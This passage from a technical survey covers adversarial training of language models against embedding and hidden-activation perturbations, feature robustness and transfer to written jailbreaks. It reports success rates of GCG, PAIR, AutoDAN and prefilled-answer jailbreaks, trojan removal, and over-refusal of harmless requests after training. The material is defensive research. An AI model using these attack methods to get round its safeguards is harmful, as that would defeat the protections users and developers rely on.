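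The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher. It studies one small model, and the versions it compares were equally accurate on only one task. It is good evidence that embedding-space training can measurably change a language model's features and circuits, but weaker evidence that the changes make the model easier for a person to understand, since a circuit of 1,000 edges is still far too large to read.

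### Whether the lost features were non-robust

The results on small networks suggest that the robust GPT-2 uses fewer features because it dropped non-robust ones. This cannot be tested with Elimadi's data, because the two models' SAEs were trained separately and their features do not correspond. The robust model could also have merged related features, or its SAE could have divided them differently.

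Bereska and colleagues propose training one SAE jointly on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so that the same feature can be compared in both. Researchers could use this SAE to find the features that only the standard GPT-2 uses, then search its embedding balls for perturbations that switch them on or off. If these features predict the next token on unaltered text but are much easier to switch than the shared ones, the robust model probably dropped non-robust features.

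This test would also have to separate the model's weaknesses from the SAE's. According to Elimadi's summary of a study by Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), small changes to the input can alter the concepts an SAE appears to detect while hardly changing the language model's own activations. A feature that switches easily might therefore be fragile only in the SAE. Measuring how far the model's activations move along the feature's direction, without using the SAE's encoder, would help tell the two cases apart.

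## Perturbations of hidden activations

Token embeddings, which the attack on GPT-2 perturbed, are only the first vectors in a language model's computation. Latent adversarial training moves the attack further in. A transformer keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. If f stands for the layers up to a chosen point and g for the remaining ones, the model's output on a text x is g(f(x)). One training step then runs as follows:

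1. The model processes the text up to the chosen layer, which gives the activations h = f(x).
2. PGD searches for the vector δ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, that makes the output g(h + δ) worst.
3. The remaining layers finish the pass from h + δ.
4. An ordinary training step lowers the loss on that output, usually together with a loss on unperturbed text.

The perturbation set is a ball around the hidden activations h, so it contains altered model states rather than altered texts. The attacker can therefore change the activations at the request's own tokens, which a suffix cannot do in most chat models.

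### The untargeted and targeted forms

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the untargeted form, in which the attack raises the loss on the right answer and any wrong answer will do:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

They perturbed hidden activations to protect against failures that developers had not foreseen, such as trojans, which are hidden triggers planted through the training data. They did not expect anyone to attack the activations in practice, but a small change to them may cause a failure even if nobody can find a text that does.

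One study compared latent training with adversarial training at the input (pixels for images, embeddings for text) and with random latent perturbations. On ImageNet, it scored each method on the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack. Latent training improved this score by 68% more than pixel training did. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the advantage over embedding-space training was only about 1%. With Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, latent training removed trojans better on one dataset and embedding-space training removed them better on another. All three methods strengthened the trojans under some settings.

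Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted form for language models, in which the attack steers the model towards a particular bad answer. Each harmful request x comes with a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The attack minimises

−log P(r | h + δ) − log(1 − P(c | h + δ))

and the model then trains on the same expression with r and c exchanged, which gives the toward and away losses of R2D2. The attack only approximates an inner maximisation of the training loss. Once the refusal is already improbable, making it more so hardly changes the attacker's objective, although it still raises the training loss.

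The table gives the success rates of four attacks on Llama-3-8B-instruct. The last column combines refusal training with embedding-space and latent perturbations.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With both perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompt with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

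The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. These figures reflect latent and embedding perturbations together, so they don't isolate the effect of either. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding perturbations alone on Llama-2-7B-chat, and found that adding latent perturbations gave the best average robustness. Training on that model took over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2. In a separate comparison, untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against most attacks but much worse against GCG and prefilled answers.

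Latent adversarial training was also tested on trojans and on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. On one model with a trojan, a reward model scored the answers to triggered prompts at −6.95. Ordinary preference training raised the score to −1.27, and latent perturbations raised it to 2.78. In the unlearning experiments on biology and cybersecurity, retraining on two examples recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without latent training and 59.9% with it, so the knowledge was harder to recover but still present.

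### Work since 2024

Later researchers have mostly applied the method to new data or reduced the resources it needs. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains on 66 statements about personality traits, none of which mention harms, whereas earlier work used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses the targeted form of the method to stop models from leaking private information.

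The inner search still takes most of the computation, about two thirds with eight PGD steps in He, Lin and colleagues' *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026). They search for the perturbation on a pruned copy of the model and apply it to the full one. Together with a more efficient way of updating the model, this cuts computation per step by 29.6% on average but moderately reduces robustness.

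Some methods with "adversarial" in their names omit the inner maximisation, so they don't search for a perturbation. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), for example, adds normalised random vectors to the hidden activations and trains on the result.

### Choosing the layer, the norm and the radius

Researchers choose the layer mainly by trial and error. Casper and colleagues tried many layers and settled on early ones, the third of 24 in the text classifier and the fourth of 32 in Llama 2. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit on δ. He and colleagues found that the small trained module that repairs perturbed activations worked poorly in late layers, though this concerns where to place the defence, not the attack.

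The usual norm is L2, which treats all directions in the residual stream alike. Unlike pixels, neurons in a hidden layer may have different ranges, so Casper and colleagues also tried a norm that allows larger changes to neurons whose activations vary more. They found no clear difference in the results. They also clipped each perturbed activation to the range found in the current batch, to keep the attack away from irrelevant regions of activation space.

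The radius also comes from a search over values, and Casper and colleagues concede that it is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way. To compare layers fairly, they set it to a fixed share of the activations' length. Others use absolute numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6.0 at the embeddings and three later layers, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses 2.0 at four layers in each of three models from different developers.

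### A distance that moves during training

The attack measures distance in the model's activation space, which changes during training. A model can therefore meet the constraint by changing the scale of its activations instead of what it computes. It can do the same with token embeddings when the perturbation radius is absolute, but hidden layers provide many more places to do so.

Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 3 and feeds the output through a weight of 2, contributing 6. An attack that adds 0.5 to the activation raises the contribution to 7. If training makes the activation ten times larger and the weight ten times smaller, the unit still contributes 30 × 0.2 = 6, but the same attack raises this only to 6.1. An attack limited to a fixed radius therefore has a tenth of the effect it had before. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*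 (2023) proves that such a rescaling leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged for every input.

In many transformers, each layer normalises the residual stream before reading it, which removes its overall length. If the embeddings and every layer's output become ten times larger, the layers read practically the same normalised vectors and the model gives the same answers. A penalty for changing the answers on harmless text, which Sheshadri and colleagues used with Llama 3, therefore does not prevent rescaling. Low-rank adapters, which restrict training to small additions to the weight matrices, prevent uniform rescaling, but an adapter of rank 64 can still stretch up to 64 directions.

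In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found that when they perturbed hidden units with unbounded activations in image networks, the networks responded by making those activations very large. Fine-tuning a language model for a few hundred steps leaves less time for this, but measuring activation lengths before and after training would show how much they grow.

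An L2 attack is equally strong after the activations are rotated, because the L2 ball has the same shape in every direction. Rotation can change the strength of an L-infinity attack, because the attacker can move a score much further when the score depends on many coordinates instead of a few. Training against an L-infinity ball would therefore favor models that place each important feature on its own neuron, which might also make neurons easier to interpret.

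When the perturbations apply to hidden activations, whether a feature is robust depends on how the model represents it. Under an L2 ball of radius ε, a linear feature with usefulness ρ keeps a worst-case correlation of ρ − ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the perturbed vectors along the feature's direction. For pixels, the data fix σ, but in a hidden layer, training can raise it. With ρ = 0.6 and ε = 2, a feature with σ = 2 has a worst-case correlation of −0.4 and is non-robust. If the model stretches that direction tenfold, the worst case becomes 0.5 and the feature is robust, although the texts, the labels and the property that the feature detects have not changed.

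If the perturbation's radius is set relative to the activations' length, a network can't weaken the attack by scaling up all its activations equally. Rotating the hidden vector instead of adding to it also prevents this, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that rotation regularised their networks much less than additive perturbation of the input. Under either method, training can still change the distances between activations relative to their length. Suppose two classes lie at (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a boundary midway between them. Each is less than 6 degrees from the boundary, so an attacker who can rotate the vector by 5 degrees almost reaches it. If training shrinks the shared coordinate from 10 to 1, the angle grows to 45 degrees.

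Sheshadri and colleagues fitted the ball to the data by rescaling the activations so that they varied equally in every direction, limiting δ in the rescaled space and then reversing the scaling. This removed less of the model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books but preserved more of its general ability. They also added low-rank adapters, so the shape of the ball may not be the cause. There is also a theoretical reason for caution about this scaling. In Ilyas and colleagues' example with two normally distributed classes, robust training changes the classifier because the distance used to limit the attacker differs from the one defined by the data's variation. Scaling the ball by the variation within each class removes this difference, so robust training leaves the classifier's direction unchanged.

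Stretching the activations reorganises them if it moves harmful and harmless requests apart relative to other differences, much as "good" and "bad" were separated in Miyato and colleagues' embeddings, whereas uniform rescaling changes only the numbers. Attacks made of ordinary tokens also succeeded less often against Sheshadri and colleagues' models, which shows that the models did more than rescale.

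### Whether hidden layers are closer to meaning

Hidden layers may encode meaning better than embeddings do, which would be a reason to accept a learned distance. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so "bank" has one vector for both rivers and money. Its hidden activations also depend on the preceding words and can distinguish the two senses. Casper and colleagues describe hidden representations as more compressed, abstract and structured than inputs, and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) argues that training at this level can produce more persistent changes. If they are right, a small step in a hidden layer may correspond to a change of meaning, whereas a small step from an embedding usually does not reach another word's embedding.

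Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give some evidence for this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took the activations of two prompts at the last token after the first layer, replaced one with mixtures of the two, and measured how the final activations changed. When the prompts were dissimilar, the final activations hardly changed while the mixture was close to either original, but changed sharply in between. When the prompts were similar, such as one ending in "mist" and the other in "dust", the change was gradual. They infer that the activation space divides into stable regions that correspond to differences in meaning, with boundaries that sharpen with training and model size.

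The prompts in one dissimilar pair differ only in whether they end with "was very" or "was in", so the regions may reflect which word should come next more than what a reader would understand the prompts to mean. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in larger Qwen2 models. A straight line between two real activations need not resemble the direction of an adversarial perturbation.

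The preference for early layers fits the abstraction argument poorly. If abstraction were the main advantage of perturbing hidden activations, the middle of the network should be a better place to attack than the third or fourth layer. Early perturbations pass through more of the model, which may matter more than abstraction.

Perturbations that come close to changing a request's meaning also create a problem, because adversarial training keeps the original label. If δ erases the information that a request is harmful, the altered hidden state may match that of a harmless request, but the model is still trained to refuse. This could teach it to refuse harmless requests. That does not seem to have happened in the Llama 3 experiment, where the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests.

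### How latent training changed refusal in Llama 2

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama-2-7b-chat: one with only its original safety tuning, one trained further against embedding perturbations, and one trained further against perturbations at layer 4. They used Casper and colleagues' code with an L2 limit.

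They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair, mainly at the last token in layer 14 of 32. Singular value decomposition then finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of these differences, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the next largest share, and so on.

| Training | First component | Second component |
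|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | 49.43% | 4.76% |
| Embedding-space | 43.76% | 4.79% |
| Latent | about 54% | about 20% |

Two directions account for about 74% of the variance after latent training, compared with about 54% and 49% in the other models. The main change is in the second component. Abbas and colleagues had expected that perturbing the activations would instead spread refusal over more directions.

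Latent training had a mixed effect on robustness. Refusal depends heavily on a few directions, so someone with access to a model's internals can weaken refusal by interfering with those directions. The latent-trained model withstood interference based on the original model's directions somewhat better than the original did. It did much worse than the embedding-trained model against interference based on its own directions, and slightly worse than the original, though the difference from the original could be chance. The latent-trained model's main direction also affected the other two models more strongly than their own directions did.

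The original model had no additional training, so the embedding-trained model is the better comparison, and the difference in concentration between those two is larger. No version was trained on random perturbations of the same size. The study covers one model and one set of instructions.

### Whether concentrated means interpretable

A behaviour that depends on two directions is easier to locate, monitor and edit than one spread over hundreds. The latent-trained model's direction also worked on other models, which is better evidence than the variance shares because it shows that the direction influences refusal rather than merely accompanying it. But Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly what their directions mean. One harmful instruction asks for a program and its harmless counterpart asks for health tips, so the differences also include topic and format. Nobody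 rated the second component, and it could represent any of these.

Stretching could also produce these figures. If the ordinary model's first component became 1.4 times longer and its second 2.7 times longer, with all else unchanged, their shares would be 54% and 20%. Training against perturbations of a fixed radius favors lengthening the directions on which the model's answer depends. This remains a conjecture because the attack acted at layer 4 and the measurements come from later in the network. Measuring the absolute lengths of the differences would test it.

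Repetitive training data may also concentrate the activations. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measured concentration in a 1-billion-parameter model by the stable rank, which is 1 divided by the first component's share. The three versions of Llama 2 have stable ranks of about 2.0, 2.3 and 1.9. The stable rank of the first words a model learns to produce when refusing is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common one, so it is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token and 4 if four openings are equally common. In Labunets's experiments, more varied openings went with less concentrated activations and refusal that was harder to remove. A concentrated direction may partly reflect a habit of saying "I'm sorry" rather than a clear concept of harm.

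Simpler geometry can also accompany failure. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial inputs themselves collapse a language model's activations from many small-scale features into fewer dominant ones. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, 2026) reports that, in small networks trained on handwritten digits, ranking defences by accuracy under attack can give the opposite order to ranking them by the stability of their representations. Concentration makes refusal easier to study, much as the smaller circuits did in the GPT-2 experiment, but whether a person can understand the result must be tested separately.

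### Comparison with the L2 ball

A ball around hidden activations, like one around embeddings, is easy to search and needs no list of synonyms. Once researchers have chosen the layers, the same rule applies to every text. The targeted form needs pairs of good and bad answers for its loss, but these pairs do not limit which changes the attacker may make.

Most points in the ball are probably states that no text can produce. Casper and colleagues consider this useful because it lets the attack reach failures that no known input triggers. As with embeddings, people cannot check whether a perturbed activation should keep its label. For refusals, researchers require the same answer throughout the ball, which is a decision about how the model should behave, not a finding about what the altered state means.

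Nothing outside the model fixes the scale of hidden activations either. Even within one model, a perturbation of radius 2.0 can be large at the first training step and negligible at the last.

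## How the perturbation set decides which features are robust

The perturbation sets for text permit very different changes, so it helps to write the set explicitly into the definition of a robust feature from Ilyas and colleagues. Let S be a rule that gives each input x its perturbation set S(x), and let y be the label, +1 or −1. The worst-case correlation of a feature f with the label is then

γ(f, S) = E[ inf over x′ ∈ S(x) of y f(x′) ]

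and a useful feature is robust under S if γ(f, S) is above zero.

In the experiment on small networks, for example, Elimadi divides the features into strong, robust ones and weak, non-robust ones. This division holds only for attackers whose budget weights every feature equally, as an L2 budget does. An attacker who could change each feature by up to half its own usual size would do the same relative damage to strong and weak features, so the division would disappear.

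An attack can miss the worst input, so it gives only an upper bound on γ. It can prove that a feature is non-robust, but not that it is robust. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the same point about features that interpretability tools extract from language models. It measures how much the 20 most active features change under attack, and notes that another input could change them more.

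### Two consequences of the definition

Enlarging the perturbation set can only remove robust features. Suppose T(x) contains S(x) for every x. The lowest value of y f over T(x) cannot be higher than the lowest value over S(x), so γ(f, T) ≤ γ(f, S). Every feature that is robust under T is therefore robust under S.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, apply this reasoning to word embeddings. A model that is robust throughout a ball around a sentence's embeddings is also robust to every word substitution inside that ball, but the converse is generally false. If the ball contains no other word, the guarantee covers only the original sentence.

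If neither perturbation set contains the other, one feature can be robust only under the first set and another only under the second. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives an example in which the two sets conflict completely. One input coordinate, x₀, is +1 or −1 and usually equals the label y. Each of d further coordinates is almost pure noise, with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

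If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sum of the weak coordinates averages 300y with a standard deviation of 100, so it predicts the label very well. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move this sum by 600, enough to reverse its average, but can only reduce x₀ from 1 to 0.94. An L1 attacker, whose budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, can reverse x₀ with a budget of 2 but can move the sum of the weak coordinates by only 2. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can have an average error rate below 50% over these two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They note that real data are much more complex.

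Combining two sets can also remove features that are robust under each one separately. Suppose y f is 1 on every review. One attack can lower it to −0.8 only on short reviews, and another only on long reviews. If half the reviews are short, each attack leaves an average of 0.1, so the feature is robust under each. An attacker who can choose between the attacks for each review lowers the average to −0.8.

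### One review and five features

The review "The acting was dull and the plot was slow" has nine words. Suppose each word is one token with an embedding of length 1. Feature A is the projection of the mean embedding onto a fixed direction, and positive values indicate a negative review. Its value here is 0.15, so its margin, the amount by which an attacker must lower it to reach zero, is also 0.15. Suppose also that every review has nine words and the same margin on its correct side, so we can judge A's robustness from this one review.

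If the attacker can move each embedding by 0.1, moving all nine against A's direction lowers the projection of their mean onto that direction by 0.1. A still has a margin of 0.05, so it is robust.

Now suppose the attacker may replace words with others whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.6 with the original. The two embeddings are then √(2 × 0.4), or about 0.894, apart. One substitution therefore moves the mean by 0.894/9, or 0.099, which is not enough to reverse A. Two substitutions can lower the mean by 0.199, which is enough.

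The ball always includes the movement that lowers A the most, but two substitutions lower it by their maximum amount only if the vocabulary contains replacements that point directly against A. If both replacements had a cosine of 0.5 with that direction instead of 1, together they would lower A by only 0.099. Whether A fails under two substitutions therefore depends on the available words.

Feature B projects the mean embedding on a different direction and has a margin of 0.05. Suppose no permitted substitution changes a word's projection on this direction. This could happen if, for example, the direction encodes part of speech and the lists only pair words with the same part of speech. B is then robust to any number of permitted substitutions, but a perturbation within the ball can lower its margin by 0.1 and make it negative. Together, A and B prove the second consequence for text. The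 result for B also depends on how the ball is defined. If the limit of 0.1 applied to the whole review instead of each token, the mean could move by at most 0.1/√9, or 0.033, and B would be robust to the ball too.

The table adds three features that concern particular tokens. It shows whether each feature still indicates a negative review after the worst permitted change to this review.

| Feature | Two word substitutions | One character edit | 20-token suffix | Ball of 0.1 per token |
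|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (mean embedding, margin 0.15) | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Survives |
| B (mean embedding, margin 0.05) | Survives | Can fail | Can fail | Fails |
| Contains the token "dull" | Fails | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Contains any negative adjective | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Last token is "slow" | Fails | Fails | Fails | Survives |

A character edit can damage A more than a synonym can, because a misspelled word may have an unrelated embedding. Two embeddings at right angles are √2 apart, and swapping one for the other can lower the mean's projection by 0.157. A suffix can add enough tokens to outweigh the original ones. The nine original projections sum to 1.35, and adding 20 tokens with a projection of −0.1 each lowers the sum to −0.65.

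Replacing "dull" with "boring" removes the exact token but leaves a negative adjective, if the substitution lists preserve sentiment. Misspelling "dull" leaves "slow" intact, though a second edit could remove that too. The last-token feature fails when a suffix is added because it depends on position. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for images, where a small shift can hide a predictive pixel by moving it to one of many positions.

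A perturbed embedding does not belong to any token, so evaluating the last three features requires a rule for assigning it to one. The table treats each vector as its nearest token and assumes that no other token's embedding is within 0.2 of the original. A real network has no such rule, so if it detects "dull" through a projection with a small margin, a perturbation within the ball can make the detector fail, just as it can with B.

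The table also covers only a negative review, while γ averages over both classes. An attacker who can add a suffix to favourable reviews can append "dull" to all of them. If the word originally appeared in 5% of negative reviews and 1% of favourable ones, it would afterwards appear in 5% and 100%, and its correlation with the label would reverse. The same happens to the negative-adjective feature unless every negative review already contains a negative adjective. A character edit can also create the word, because "full" is one edit from "dull".

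A column for hidden activations would require choosing a model, because the same radius can reverse a feature in one model and barely affect it in another, depending on how each model scales and arranges its activations. Embedding balls also depend on the model, but the example uses assumed lengths and distances instead.

### The relabelled-data experiment

These definitions would matter little if models used no useful, non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on images by building a training set in which only such features could teach the correct classes:

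1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class t, either at random or by a fixed rule that sent each class to another.
3. Within a small ball around the image, they searched for the change that made the classifier most confident in t.
4. They labelled the altered image t and trained a new classifier, in the ordinary way, on these images alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on unaltered images with their correct labels.

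To a person, the training set looks mislabelled because a picture that still looks like a dog may be labelled "cat". If the small changes had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing about real cats from them.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
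| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the other dataset. The fixed rule is the stricter test. With random targets, small changes can add a little robust evidence for the target class t, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh showing that a classifier can learn slightly from that evidence. With the fixed rule, the visible features of a dog always appear with the same wrong label, so a classifier that relies on them does worse on the real test images.

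Springer and colleagues repeated both versions and obtained lower figures that were still above chance, 46.8% and 21.9% on CIFAR-10 and 49.2% and 38.3% on smaller nine-class ImageNet pictures. The effect also depends on the first classifier. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) suggests that classifiers with a thicker boundary, or a more gradual transition between classes, produce changes that are more random and carry fewer non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier learns nothing from some adversarial changes, and cite examples constructed by Nakkiran.

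Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are useful in general. They made one set of images that contained mainly the features of an ordinary classifier (non-robust images) and another that contained mainly those of a robust classifier (robust images), then trained new networks on each set by several methods. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained on the non-robust images scored 0.645 with ordinary supervised training, 0.141 with a diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered views of the same image. Networks trained on the robust images scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775 with the same three methods.

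This matters for language models, which learn mainly by predicting text instead of class labels. A text classifier's non-robust features may be of little use to these models. But Li and colleagues took their non-robust features from a supervised classifier, so a network trained by another method could still have non-robust features of its own.

### What a version on text would need

No one seems to have published a version of the relabelled-data experiment on text. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) extends the explanation to text, but cites Ilyas and colleagues' work on images.

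The closest copy of the method would perturb token embeddings. The altered training examples would then be lists of vectors instead of sentences. Rounding each vector to its nearest token would usually restore the original sentence, leaving ordinary text with wrong labels. A new model that used the same embeddings as the first could train on the vectors directly, but the experiment could then show only that the features are useful for those embeddings. Ilyas and colleagues were able to train networks of different designs on the same altered images, and they got similar results.

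Word substitutions produce real sentences that any model can take as input. With film reviews in two classes, researchers would search each review's substitution set for a version that the first classifier puts in the opposite class, and give it that label. They would then train a new classifier on the altered reviews. If it learned only ordinary sentiment, it would score well below 50% on unaltered reviews, because all its training labels were reversed. A score above 50% would mean that the cues introduced by the substitutions outweighed the sentiment that readers see. Repeating the experiment with the same number of random substitutions would show whether the adversarial search was responsible.

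The main obstacle is that many substitutions change how a reader would label the sentence. The new label may then be correct, and the classifier learns ordinary sentiment from it. Human raters would have to remove such cases, which could leave little data. TextFooler's success rate was under 20% with Morris and colleagues' stricter constraints. At that rate, 6,920 training sentences would yield fewer than 1,400 altered ones.

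Text also allows a simpler test that images do not. Suppose a feature is +1 if a review contains "film", −1 if it contains "movie" and 0 otherwise. Counting the two words in labelled reviews shows whether the feature is useful. If the substitution lists pair the words, the attacker can always choose the one that points to the wrong class, so the feature is non-robust. Even a slight difference in how favourable and unfavourable reviewers use the two words would therefore prove that useful, non-robust features exist in text. The full experiment would still be needed to show whether such features are enough to classify reviews.

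### Brittle features that carry meaning

In images, non-robust features mostly look like noise, but in text they can carry meaning. Negation is the clearest example. "The acting was dull" and "The acting was not dull" differ by one short word, yet a sentiment model should give them opposite labels.

Under the definition of γ, every altered text keeps its original label y. If the attacker may delete "not", a feature that tracks negation correctly changes value and counts as non-robust, while a feature unaffected by "not" counts as robust. The same happens when a masked language model proposes "very" as a substitute for "not". Training against such a perturbation set would teach a model to ignore negation.

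Tramèr and colleagues analyse this failure in a small example. One input coordinate is +0.5 or −0.5 and determines the correct answer. A second is +1 or −1 and agrees with the answer on nearly all the collected data, but is almost unrelated to it in general. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.99 can flip the sign of the first coordinate but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate is therefore accurate and robust on the collected data but inaccurate in general.

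Feature A has a similar weakness. If "not" has a projection of zero on A's direction, changing the review to "The acting was not dull and the plot was not slow" only lowers A from 0.15 to 1.35/11, or about 0.12, which still indicates a negative review. To reverse A's sign, each "not" would need a projection below −0.675, but then "not" would also count as praise in "not good". A is therefore robust in the embedding ball but cannot represent negation.

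One remedy is to replace y with y(x′), the label that a careful reader would give the altered text:

E[ inf over x′ ∈ S(x) of y(x′) f(x′) ]

Under this definition, a feature is robust to inserting or deleting "not" if it responds correctly to negation, but not if it ignores it. Someone must label the altered texts. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose generating these texts with linguistic rules. Their "shallow negation" rule turns "the movie was good" into sentences such as "the movie was not good" and "it is false that the movie is good". A model is robust to the rule if its average performance on these sentences is at most slightly below its usual performance. This tests models rather than features, and measures average rather than worst-case performance.

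Correcting the label does not answer the whole objection, because a meaningful feature can be brittle even when the label stays the same. A reader still understands "The acting was nt dull", but a model that recognises only the exact token "not" will miss the negation. Evidence for an object in a photograph is usually spread over many pixels, whereas in this sentence the word "not" alone reverses the meaning. Adversarial training on misspellings could teach the model to recognise "nt" or to rely less on negation. Comparing accuracy on correctly spelled negated sentences before and after training would help distinguish the two.

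## Whether robustness carries over between perturbation sets

If training against one perturbation set protected a model against all the others, researchers could use whichever set takes the least compute to search. Balls around token embeddings would be the obvious choice, because PGD can search them in a few gradient steps. A feature can be robust under one set and non-robust under another, but robustness could still transfer if the model makes little use of such features, or if the smoothness it learns inside a ball extends beyond it. Several groups have therefore trained models on one set and attacked them with another.

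### From embedding balls to written attacks

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux and colleagues asked whether training on perturbed embeddings protects chat models against attacks made of ordinary text. They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each harmful request, ten gradient steps moved each token's embedding within an L2 ball to make a harmful answer more likely. The model then learned to make that answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. The radius was 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, so the ball around most tokens probably contained no other token.

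Their main method, CAT, also trains on harmless conversations so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. A second method, CAPO, needs no such data because its loss compares the trained model's probabilities with those of the original model. Both need far less compute than R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes. R2D2 uses about 128.5 times as many forward and backward passes to generate one adversarial example, and 299 times as many over the whole training run.

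Xhonneux and colleagues report large gains in robustness against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, a genetic search for jailbreak prompts. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues retested the published CAT version of Zephyr 7B and repeated the training themselves. They used 40 harmful requests, so each accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Attack | Original model | Published CAT model | Repeated training |
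|---|---|---|---|
| None (the request alone) | 82.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 87.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| AutoDAN | 95% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GCG | 77.5% | 15% | 22.5% |

The original model complied with 82.5% of the requests without any attack, so much of the improvement comes from learning to refuse at all. A copy trained on the same requests and refusals, without perturbations, would show how much the embedding balls add. Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3 included this control, though it combined embedding and latent perturbations. Refusal training alone gave most of the protection against GCG, but PAIR's success rate fell only when the perturbations were added. Perturbing a model's internal vectors therefore seems to give some protection against written attacks, but comparisons with the original model exaggerate it.

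For perturbations of hidden activations, transfer also depends on which tokens the defence covers. He et al. trained text classifiers against perturbed activations, then attacked them by adding tokens to the end of the text. The classifiers remained vulnerable when their repair module acted only on the last token, but attacks succeeded much less often when it covered a window of tokens at the end of the text.

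### The loss of helpfulness

Robustness to written attacks is of little use if the model also refuses harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of R2D2 had missed this problem because the safety tests used the model's chat template, the standard formatting for conversations, but most helpfulness tests did not. The researchers wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the style of HarmBench's harmful ones and submitted them with the template. The R2D2 model often refused, while the CAT and CAPO models refused much less often.

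Later tests found a larger loss of helpfulness for CAT as well. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), Fu and Wang applied it to six models with a radius of 0.05. They measured helpfulness by how often a judge model preferred each model's answers over those of an older reference model, after correcting for length. Each cell gives the result before and after training.

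| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

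Both attacks succeeded less often on all six models, so the protection is not specific to one model. But answer quality also fell on all six, and collapsed on Mistral-7B, even though Fu and Wang had relaxed the limits on the training loss to preserve helpfulness. The drop in helpfulness varies with the training recipe and the test. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the published CAT model of Zephyr still answered 97.5% of the 40 harmless requests. Their own method gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. On Llama-3-8B, one version of it reduced average attack success to zero but scored only 65% on the harmless requests.

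### A theory of transfer from embeddings to inputs

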